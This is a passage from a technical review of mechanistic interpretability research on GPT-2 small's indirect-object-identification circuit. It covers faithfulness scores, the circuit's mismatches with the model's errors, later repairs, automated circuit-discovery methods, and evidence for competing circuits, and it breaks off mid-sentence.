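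The choice of faithfulness threshold can also change a conclusion. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the effect, and reports scores above 100% as overshoot instead of capping them. The 2022 score of 87% would narrowly pass. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one. At 85% faithfulness the two models needed circuits of equal size, but closer to 100% the normally trained model needed a much larger one.

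## Where the circuit and the model give different answers

The scores so far are averages over ordinary IOI prompts, nearly all of which GPT-2 small gets right. These averages can't show how the circuit behaves when the prompts change, or on the rare prompts where the model prefers the wrong name. Researchers have compared the circuit's answers directly with the model's in both cases. When a prompt repeats "Mary", the circuit prefers that name more strongly than the model does. On ordinary prompts, the circuit doesn't reproduce most of the model's errors.

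### Prompts that repeat "Mary"

Wang and colleagues found that prompts that repeat both names, for which the three-step algorithm gives no answer, can cause the full model to make mistakes. They left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to future work. In 2024, other researchers ran the circuit on similar prompts, which they called DoubleIO and TripleIO after the number of times the indirect object appears. One DoubleIO prompt is the Mary and John sentence with "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink.

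| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

On DoubleIO prompts, the model still favours "Mary" by odds of about 8 to 1, and the circuit favours "Mary" even more. A third mention of Mary lowers the model's logit difference further but raises the circuit's.

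The researchers traced the circuit's high scores to the knockout procedure and named the effect S2 hacking. The 2022 circuit keeps its duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following consequences:

1. In the full model, these heads also run at the second "Mary", where they can detect that her name is a repeat.
2. In the circuit, the test replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average that contains no such signal.
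3. The S-inhibition heads then receive a repetition signal from the second "John" only.
4. The name movers avoid "John" and copy "Mary", much as they would on an ordinary prompt.

The ablation has in effect removed the difficulty that the new prompts were meant to create. If this fully explains the difference, keeping the same heads at the second "Mary" should lower the circuit's score towards the model's.

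The researchers also searched for circuits from scratch on the new prompts. They found all the original heads, and the connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

The overlap supports part of that claim, since the model does seem to use the same heads on these prompts. But the circuit's high scores don't support it, because they come from removing something the model uses. A circuit that scores 259% doesn't explain the model, even though it gives the right answer. The heads generalise better than the 2022 account of where they act and what they receive does.

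S2 hacking also doesn't explain why the full model succeeds when both names repeat. A forum post from August 2026 offers a clue by comparing 128 pairs of prompts that differ only in the name of a park, such as "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park". The extra "Mary" lowered the average logit difference by only 0.23 and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name from 95.4% to 94.5%.

The duplicate token heads detected the extra "Mary", attending from it back to the first "Mary" with a weight of about 0.55. The S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it, and something else must guide the S-inhibition heads to the giver's name. The post reports attention patterns without patching, so its results can't show what that is.

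### Different signals in the same heads

The model may use the shared heads differently even across ordinary IOI prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It extends Franco and Crovella's method, which splits a head's attention score into contributions along particular directions. Each circuit records the components involved and the directions, or signals, through which one component influences another's attention. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 connections.

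They then grouped the circuits by how many connections and signals they shared. The circuits fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts ("Mary and John ... John") and one for BABA prompts ("John and Mary ... John"). The 15 sentence templates made no clear difference within each group. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, the groups followed the wording more than the order of the names.

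Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receives very different signals in each. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, based on texts where that signal was strong. On BABA prompts, four heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a parallel pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". On ABBA prompts, where the indirect object comes first, the descriptions are vaguer and refer to parallel or repeated structure.

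Franco and colleagues interpret these as different mechanisms for finding the right name, but we would expect some of the contrast from the 2022 account too. The position signal steers the name movers away from the second name on ABBA prompts and the first on BABA prompts, so the inputs to head 9.9 should point in roughly opposite directions. A single mechanism could produce that result if only the position signal changed between the two prompt types.

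The "second item" signal on the indirect object is harder to fit into the 2022 account because it acts through the name mover's keys, which Wang and colleagues expected to matter little. However, the descriptions of the signals are tentative, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test for a meaningful description. The comparison also includes only prompts that the model answered correctly.

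Results like these make shared heads weaker evidence that the circuit generalizes. If head 9.9 can receive different signals on two versions of the same sentence, finding it again on DoubleIO prompts doesn't show that it works the same way there.

### Ordinary prompts on which only the circuit fails

A circuit can also fail to match the model when the task is unchanged. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the IOI prompts on which the circuit differs most from the model. They used resample ablation on the connections outside the circuit and tested a million pairs of an IOI prompt and a replacement prompt. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

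When the replacement prompt had the same place and object as the original, the average divergence was 0.59. One combination in a thousand exceeded 3.85, and the largest value was 8.83. In all ten of the worst cases the paper lists, the model's top prediction was the right name and the circuit's was the subject. In the first, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit more than six points above its next choice.

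Misleading replacement values could explain some of these failures. In three of the ten cases, including this one, the replacement prompt happened to contain the subject's name, but in the other seven it didn't.

Seven of the ten cases involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears, but they did not identify those parts. Basketballs also appear among the worst cases, so the romantic theme may not be the right description. Still, the object clearly affects how well the circuit matches the model.

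The researchers' main test was harsher because it allowed the replacement prompt to have a different place and object. The average divergence rose to 5.15, and in most of the ten worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them". They defend this test by arguing that the published algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. That is true of the choice between "Mary" and "John", but the KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary, and the 2022 circuit was not meant to explain why the model avoids "them". The test with matching places and objects is therefore fairer to the circuit.

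### Which prompts the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small prefers the subject on just under 1% of IOI prompts. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), a LessWrong post, shows that these errors have a pattern, which makes them harder for an explanation to ignore than random errors would be. The post tests the model on every BABA prompt that the original names, places, objects and templates can produce, about 9 million. The model preferred the subject on 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 prompts.

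Many of the errors involved particular pairs of names. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the mean logit difference was 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model must have chosen the wrong name about half the time. The mean across Lisa's other recipients was 1.82, though the model also did poorly when the recipient was Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay.

These errors are much rarer in larger models, at 0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large, and a similar search found no obvious pattern in those models' errors. In GPT-2 small, however, something about the names changes the answer in a repeatable way. An algorithm that only checks which name occurs twice would treat Lisa and Katie like any other pair.

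#### The trouble with "the keys"

In the sparse-feature audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the model failed on nearly all of the 45 prompts about "the keys". These failures may not reveal another pattern, because the audit scores the first word the model writes. A continuation such as "the" counts as a failure even if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

The audit's attempt to explain the failures is more useful as a warning than as an explanation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal state before layer 8 into 24,576 features, then looked for those more active on failures. The strongest was on average 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatic label was "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of "keys".

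They then removed this feature from the model's state on the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but the number of right answers fell from three to two. When they generated new sets of prompts with different random seeds, failure rates on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one of five runs. The feature is therefore only associated with what the model writes, although the object reliably affects it.

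The effect also matters little for the 2022 results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they took their eight objects from Wang and colleagues' lists, but the eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for the standard dataset don't include keys.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit on the model's errors, using the 2022 definition of success. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and kept all 884 that it got wrong and 10,000 of those it got right. They then measured how often the circuit chose the same name as the model in each group.

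| Ablation | Average score (1 = full model) | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With mean ablation, the circuit scores higher than the 0.87 it scored in 2022. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 ABC prompts for each template, and Miller and colleagues had found that larger samples raise the score. But this circuit chooses the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the model chooses the wrong one.

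With resample ablation, the circuit agrees with the model's errors most often, but it also chooses the subject on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model gets right. Some of its agreement on errors may just reflect this greater tendency to choose the subject.

Circuits found by automatic search mostly did little better. With mean ablation, a circuit found by ACDC reproduced 11.8% of the model's errors, and circuits found by Edge Pruning averaged 11.4%. A third method, EAP-IG, reached 41.7% with a circuit of 6,498 connections, about 16 times as many as in the ACDC circuit. All three methods selected circuits to match the model's predictions on every prompt, including the ones it got wrong, so their low scores don't come from selecting only for right answers.

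#### How averages hide the errors

The errors are so rare that they hardly affect an average. A separate test set in the same study had 26,000 prompts and 225 errors. Suppose we replace the circuit with a rule that always gives the indirect object. It agrees with the model on

(26,000 − 225) / 26,000 = 99.1%

of the prompts, yet it reproduces none of the errors and contains no information about how GPT-2 small works. The 26-head circuit does slightly worse than this rule. On the same prompts it reproduced 99.34% of the right answers and 14.22% of the errors, which works out to 98.6% agreement overall.

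The mean logit difference is just as insensitive. If a circuit is off by one point on every error and exact everywhere else, its average changes by less than 0.01.

These errors count against the circuit's completeness even if the circuit only has to explain how the model succeeds. They occur on prompts from the original task, and whatever part of the model causes them affects the choice between the two names.

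#### Close calls and shifted scores

The missing errors may have a less interesting explanation. In most of GPT-2 small's errors, the two names may have nearly equal scores, so even a small inaccuracy in the circuit could change the answer.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing 805 of the 884 errors with right answers that were about equally close. With mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of these right answers but only 14.8% of the paired errors. Closeness therefore explains little of the gap for this circuit. It explains more for EAP-IG, where matching reduced the gap from 57 percentage points to 40.

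However, matching can't rule out a constant bias. If the circuit behaved exactly like the model but added half a point to the indirect object's score, it would reproduce all of the model's close right answers and none of its close errors. Adding half a point to the subject's score would then restore all those errors.

The researchers tried a correction of this kind by adding a constant to the subject's score. They allowed the corrected circuit to lose as many right answers as their repaired circuit (described below). It still reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so a uniform bias is not the main problem.

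This comparison is important because a circuit can reproduce more errors simply by choosing the subject more often. When the replacement activations came from prompts that the model got wrong, the circuits reproduced more errors, but shifting the output scores did at least as well. Giving errors half the weight in an ACDC search raised error reproduction from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

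### Repairing the circuit

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the circuit's missing parts among 3,574 other head-position pairs, keeping the 26 heads at their original positions. They used gradients to shortlist additions, then tested them by restoring them in the circuit. The search rewarded reproducing the model's errors and penalised both size and any loss of more than half a percentage point on right answers. Finally, they removed additions that contributed too little.

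This left 63 additions, more than twice the number of nodes in the original circuit. On the test set of 26,000 prompts, which the search had not used, the results were:

| Circuit | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| Original with a constant added to the subject's score | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| Original with similar random additions | not given | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) |
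| Original with the 63 chosen additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

The repaired circuit recovers 137 errors and loses 106 right answers, a drop of 0.41 percentage points. Restoring almost any large random group of heads also helps somewhat, as we would expect when a circuit becomes more like the full model, but even the best random set recovers far fewer errors than the chosen set.

The repair also works with resample ablation, which the search did not use. Error reproduction rises from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on right answers rises from 91.4% to 97.7%. Because both rise under this ablation, the result is some of the best evidence that the additions restore real parts of the computation.

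The repair may reduce right answers by more than 0.41 points. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, the loss was 0.85 points (about 44 prompts), which exceeds the researchers' own limit. A sample of this size would normally contain only about 46 errors by the model, and the original circuit already reproduced some of them, so the repaired circuit may have agreed with the model less often overall than the original did.

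### Two missing computations

Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 recovered errors to learn how the additions changed the answer. They identified two computations missing from the 2022 circuit, one involving the object and the other involving the recipient's name.

#### The object changes the inhibition

One of the model's errors comes from the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", and the 26-head circuit gives it, but the full model prefers "Courtney". With the additions, the computation works as follows:

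1. Restored heads bring information about the object, here the bone, to later parts of the circuit.
2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the information at the second "Courtney".
3. Their altered output changes the name movers' queries.
4. The name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy that name.

The word "bone" comes after the second "Courtney", so information about it can't be present at that name. It has to influence the S-inhibition heads at the end of the sentence. This could help explain what produces these heads' queries, which is a gap in the 2022 account.

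To test the later steps, the researchers took only the change in what the S-inhibition heads read from the second mention of the subject and patched it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. This reproduced the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. The original name movers can therefore produce most of these errors with this input, without a separate set of heads that writes the wrong name.

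One experiment changed the object to "snack", but only in the information that the added heads retrieved from the object's position. The rest of the circuit ran on the original prompt. This corrected the circuit's answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the swap was repeated with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore goes through the S-inhibition heads, but its influence on the other 39 prompts must have taken another route.

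This intervention goes further than the sparse-feature audit, because changing the information about the object changes the answer. It also fits the finding that the circuit does worst on kisses and necklaces, although those tests involved the opposite kind of disagreement. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters, because the swap doesn't separate the word's meaning from its other properties.

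#### The recipient's name becomes harder to retrieve

The second computation starts much earlier. On a prompt where Vanessa gives something to Katie, the original circuit ranks "Katie" above "Vanessa", but the model ranks "Vanessa" higher. The additions to the circuit include five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) at the position of the recipient's name. These heads and later MLPs change the model's representation of "Katie", which changes the keys that the name movers use to find it.

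Because of the changed keys, the ordinary name movers retrieve "Katie" less and raise its score by less, while the negative name movers retrieve it more and lower its score by more. Both changes reduce the score of "Katie" relative to "Vanessa".

When the researchers gave the original circuit only the changed keys at the recipient's name, it reproduced the wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts. It never did so when they used the changed keys at the subject's name or at the remaining positions instead. The effect is therefore specific to the recipient's name, though it is weaker than the effect through the S-inhibition heads, which reproduced the wrong answer on 120 prompts. Some prompts are in both groups, since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137.

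The keys at the recipient's name can carry information about that name, though not about which name will be repeated, and some names may be harder to retrieve than others. This could help explain why Katie is such a difficult recipient when Lisa is the giver, but nobody has traced those errors.

The 2022 circuit already included heads 0.1 and 0.10 as duplicate token heads, but only at the second mention of the subject. The test ablated them at every other position, including the recipient's name. As with the DoubleIO prompts, the circuit is incomplete partly because it omits what its own heads do at other positions.

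## The published circuit as an answer key, and its rivals

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published lacked the 63 parts that Zhang and colleagues added in 2026. Other researchers had used it for three years as an answer key to grade programs that search for circuits automatically. A program scored well if it recovered their circuit, and lost marks for any other parts it kept. More recent work questions whether GPT-2 small has a single IOI circuit to recover.

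### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe circuit research as a three-step routine. Researchers pick a behaviour, along with prompts and a metric to measure it. They divide the model into a graph of components. Then they patch the connections one at a time to remove those that don't matter. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the last step.

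For GPT-2 small the graph has 32,491 edges. Most of them run into attention heads, because a head can receive the output of every component in earlier layers, with separate edges into its queries, keys and values. ACDC works through the edges as follows:

1. Run the model on altered prompts that lack the task, and store the activations.
2. Start with the complete graph and go to the output node.
3. Replace what one incoming edge carries with its stored value. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
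4. If the divergence grew by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for every earlier node, back to the input.

A higher τ removes more edges. ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still absent, so the order of testing can affect the result.

Conmy and colleagues used five published circuits, including the one for IOI, as answer keys. An edge that a method selected counted as correct if it was in the published circuit and as a false alarm otherwise, and they plotted the two rates over a range of thresholds. By this measure, ACDC beat two older pruning methods on IOI. Every head in their example circuit is on Wang and colleagues' list, so the circuit has no false alarms among its heads, though it may omit some. ACDC did worse on IOI when it was set to preserve the logit difference, the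 2022 metric, instead of the model's full prediction.

Testing so many edges one by one is slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two runs of the model and one backward pass to compute gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

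where zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the altered prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to v. EAP keeps the k edges with the largest scores, positive or negative.

The estimate is linear, so if the loss is flat at the original prompt but steep further on, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. EAP also can't use the KL divergence, because with nothing replaced the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where all its gradients are zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed both problems with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the altered prompt and the original. Five points were enough in the paper's experiments.

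*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) turns the search into a training problem. Each edge has an adjustable switch, and gradient descent sets all the switches together to leave few edges on while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. The method worked on a model with 13 billion parameters, but circuits in large models could still have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret.

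### An answer key with missing answers

A program can recover the right components but miss the connections that make them work together as a circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. They conclude that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

Because the published circuit has gaps, overlap with it is an even worse way to score a program. The program would lose points for each part it found that Zhang and colleagues later added, and it could get a perfect score only by missing the same parts that Wang and colleagues missed.

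Turning the 2022 account into a list of edges also loses some detail. Wang and colleagues included each head only at certain token positions, but the graph with 32,491 edges has one node per head for the whole sentence. A program that keeps heads 0.1 and 0.10 for their effect on the recipient's name therefore gets the same credit as one that keeps them for detecting the repetition. The MLPs are a bigger problem because the 2022 test left all twelve running, so the published account doesn't determine which of their edges belong in the key.

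Conmy and colleagues call overlap with the answer key an imperfect metric, and they also used measures that need no key. Their caution was justified, because Miller and colleagues later got perfect scores from the same programs on Tracr models, mainly by correcting the key to match the ablation.

### Reciting the answers

By 2026, language models could also have memorized the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, that explains what each component of a circuit does, a job that ACDC leaves to people. The agent received 20 prompts and the components of a published circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the components were 18 heads in six classes, the same numbers as in the 2022 circuit without its backup heads. The agent could read attention patterns, patch activations and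 write new prompts, and it made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one from the original paper.

The agent's explanations were competitive with the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. The answer they print correctly lists the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads, and its only mistakes are two extra duplicate token heads, 1.4 and 2.2. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations avoided the 2022 terminology, so this prior knowledge would have been easy to miss.

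Haklay and colleagues blended the agent's experimental results with scrambled copies to find out how much it relied on memory. This would not affect an agent that simply recited the paper. Accuracy changed little until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell substantially. Claude therefore used the evidence, although its steady performance at lower noise could come from either memory or an ability to interpret noisy results. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and explained them in one pass did about as well as the agent, so agreement with a published answer is a weak measure of how well a system investigates.

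Published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head on the IOI task. Haklay and colleagues checked this label on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They also tried a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped every pair of heads and scored, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more interchangeable heads were within a class than between classes. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, and random groupings averaged −0.28. This is independent support for the 2022 classes, though 0.21 is far from a clean separation.

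### Several circuits for one task

Using the published circuit as an answer key is fair only if there is one right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether there is one in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each was consistent with several arrangements of logic gates. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them. More than one algorithm passed the usual causal test perfectly, and a single algorithm could pass it at several places in the network.

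Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this ambiguity matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that works. A language model also isn't necessarily as ambiguous. XOR has only four possible inputs, which give few chances to tell two explanations apart, while the IOI templates produce millions of prompts.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, then reported competing circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small itself. They looked for "sheaves", sets of edges that can do the task while every other edge carries zero. They found two, here called A and B:

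| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

To find such pairs, Chen and colleagues extended a search method called DiscoGP. It gives each edge e an adjustable number lₑ, which a sigmoid function σ turns into a value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Training then minimises

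L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap.

The first three terms favour a set that does the task, has few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The fourth term is new:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges of an earlier set,

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph. It makes reusing an edge costly, so the next search looks elsewhere.

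A and B are an extreme case. Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds shared 18.5% of their edges. In a series of 20 searches with the penalty, the first two sets shared 213 of 1,654 edges, or 13%.

The 20 sets in that series averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges were in all of them. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking overlap as evidence that there is no common core, but the sets overlap much more than chance would predict. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common and would cover about 14,300 edges between them, while these sets cover 7,382. The searches kept returning to the same part of the graph despite a penalty for doing so. The 11 shared edges look a lot like a common core because they reached over 90% accuracy by themselves.

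#### Three edges

Chen and colleagues searched within those 11 edges for the smallest set that still worked and found a set of three. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain gives the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

They then removed the three edges from the full model and found that no single edge was necessary. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when one was removed, but fell to between 31% and 32% when any two were removed and to 31.2% when all three were. The edges form a chain, so removing one should block the route as completely as removing all three. The large drop must therefore involve more than the loss of this route.

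When Chen and colleagues ruled out all three edges in advance, the search no longer found a set of edges with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. It succeeded only when they split the task into ABBA and BABA prompts and searched on each separately. They conclude that the three edges only seem essential because IOI combines two tasks. But splitting the task makes it much easier. On ABBA prompts, a set of edges could copy the first name, and Wang and colleagues had mixed the two orders to prevent this shortcut.

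### Does the search find mechanisms or build them?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their sets, A and B, from backup heads, which contribute more when the name movers are removed. They think both sets are active while the model runs normally. The accuracy of each set alone can't establish this, because it was measured with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero.

A problem for this view is that removing A lowers accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. If B were an independent way to do the task, we might expect it to keep working, as the second chain does in Wang and colleagues' toy OR model. Either B depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the damaged model interferes with B. Neither explanation fits two mechanisms that work independently in the same model. The search also encourages this failure, because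 its completeness term penalises edge sets whose removal leaves the model working.

The three-edge set suggests how a search could build a mechanism. Head 10.7 is the main negative name mover, and in the intact model it mostly attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. In the three-edge set, nothing reaches its queries or keys, so it should spread its attention evenly across the sentence. It would then lower the score of every name, but lower "John" more because "John" occurs twice, which would leave "Mary" with the higher score. This is an inference from the wiring, but if it is right, the set gets the answer by making head 10.7 do something it doesn't normally do.

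Two features of the search give it a lot of freedom. It uses zero ablation, and it scores only which of the two names wins. Chen and colleagues also ran other search methods several times, which lets us compare some of these choices:

| Search | Ablation | Aims to match | Average edges | Edges found in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | resample | full prediction | 353 | 174 |
| ACDC | zero | full prediction | 2,195 | 302 |
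| Edge Pruning | resample | full prediction | 499 | 226 |
| Edge Pruning | resample | right name | 320 | 35 |
| DiscoGP, no penalty | zero | right name | 987 | 20 |
| DiscoGP, with penalty | zero | right name | 929 | 11 |

The number of runs may differ between methods, and more runs leave fewer edges in common, so it is safer to compare the two rows for the same method. For both ACDC and Edge Pruning, nearly half of an average circuit appeared in every run when the search had to match the full prediction under resample ablation. That share fell to 14% for ACDC with zero ablation, and to 11% for Edge Pruning when the search scored only the name. The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which the program tested heads within a layer.

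Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full prediction makes circuits look stable because it retains edges unrelated to the task. They may be right, but a test of which name the model ranks higher may also be too easy to pass to identify what the model does.

The choice of zero ablation matters because it removes constants along with information. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. An edge in A or B could also be there only to supply a constant.

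The same study offers better evidence of redundancy, because it left the rest of the model running and tested every subset of small groups of neurons. In larger models, Yavuz patched 12 neurons to change the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", and did the same with similar questions. For 17 of the 28 questions where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference. Such pairs appeared mostly when the model had lower confidence in its original answer.

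Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rival circuits should exist. They assume that every edge adds a fixed amount to the logits. If there are more possible sets of edges than distinguishable results, some sets with few edges in common must then give nearly the same logits. But this shows only that two sets agree with each other, and the proof assumes that they also agree with the full model. There may also be too few sets for the argument to work. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 removable edges, which allow 2¹⁵⁶ sets. On 1,000 prompts, even one yes-or-no result per prompt allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so counting alone can't guarantee that two sets match.

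A useful control would be to run the same search for edges that make GPT-2 small prefer "John", or to run it on a model with random weights. If the search also reached 100% accuracy in these controls, high accuracy would be weak evidence of how the trained model does IOI.

### One mechanism or many

Two circuits with different edges could still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded this from their copying task in Pythia models, where even repeated searches with the same kind of words found different circuits that performed the same computation. They suggest that a search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges.

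Their tests can detect real differences. To check this, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation in six of them that the rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules differed in what they did as well as in their edges. The researchers also found that a common shortcut, keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component instead of only the selected edges, can inflate a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

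This may be the right explanation for A and B, but their perfect scores can't confirm it. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that the full model gets right, so A and B agree on all of them. Prompts that the model gets wrong, or that repeat both names, would be a better test.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues that circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable. The study asked whether two competent analysts who made different but defensible choices would give a regulator the same account of a model. It tried 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation, replacement prompts, metric, threshold, prompt style and random seed. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criteria, and the median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common description placed the circuit in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the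 late layers.

The circuits also differed in which prompts they got right. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is close to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale cites this in reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

Many of these circuits barely do the task, which weakens the reply. About a third have only ten edges, and accuracy in the smallest group is around 51%. Two circuits that are close to guessing will have a kappa near zero regardless of their edges. The large circuits are better evidence, because they reach 95% accuracy and still have a kappa below 0.05. At that accuracy, a low kappa means that the circuits make their few mistakes on different prompts, so they are not exact substitutes. They could still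 use the same mechanism, which might fail on different prompts in each circuit. Some of the disagreement may also come from the ablation and replacement prompts, which varied between circuits along with the edges.

The studies also differ in task, model and search method, so they don't directly contradict each other. Mahale plans to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, which will at least show whether the result is specific to GPT-2 small.

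### How many edges the circuit needs

If many sets of edges can do the task, choosing the smallest does not by itself identify the real circuit, because the smallest size depends on how faithful the circuit has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* measured this dependence on IOI with EAP-IG, using two models that started from GPT-2 small and then trained on another billion tokens. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other adversarially, with small disturbances to the word embeddings that made prediction harder. The ordinary version got 99.6% of IOI prompts right, compared with 99.7% for the original GPT-2 small.

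| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary training | Share of all edges | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% | 2,000 |

For the ordinary model, raising the target from 85% to 95% made the circuit 16 times as large, so that it included about half the graph. A second ordinary model, trained on different text, needed 8,000 edges at 95%. The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiment tested only certain sizes, but the steep rise is clear. The 2022 faithfulness score of 87% would fall where this rise begins, though it came from a different test, which used heads instead of edges and mean activations instead of activations from other prompts.

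These counts are upper limits, since a better choice of edges might perform as well with fewer. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reran EAP-IG on many random samples of the prompts and kept only the edges it selected consistently. Across IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, this removed up to 80% of the edges with no loss of accuracy.

The method also guarantees that the selected edges stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

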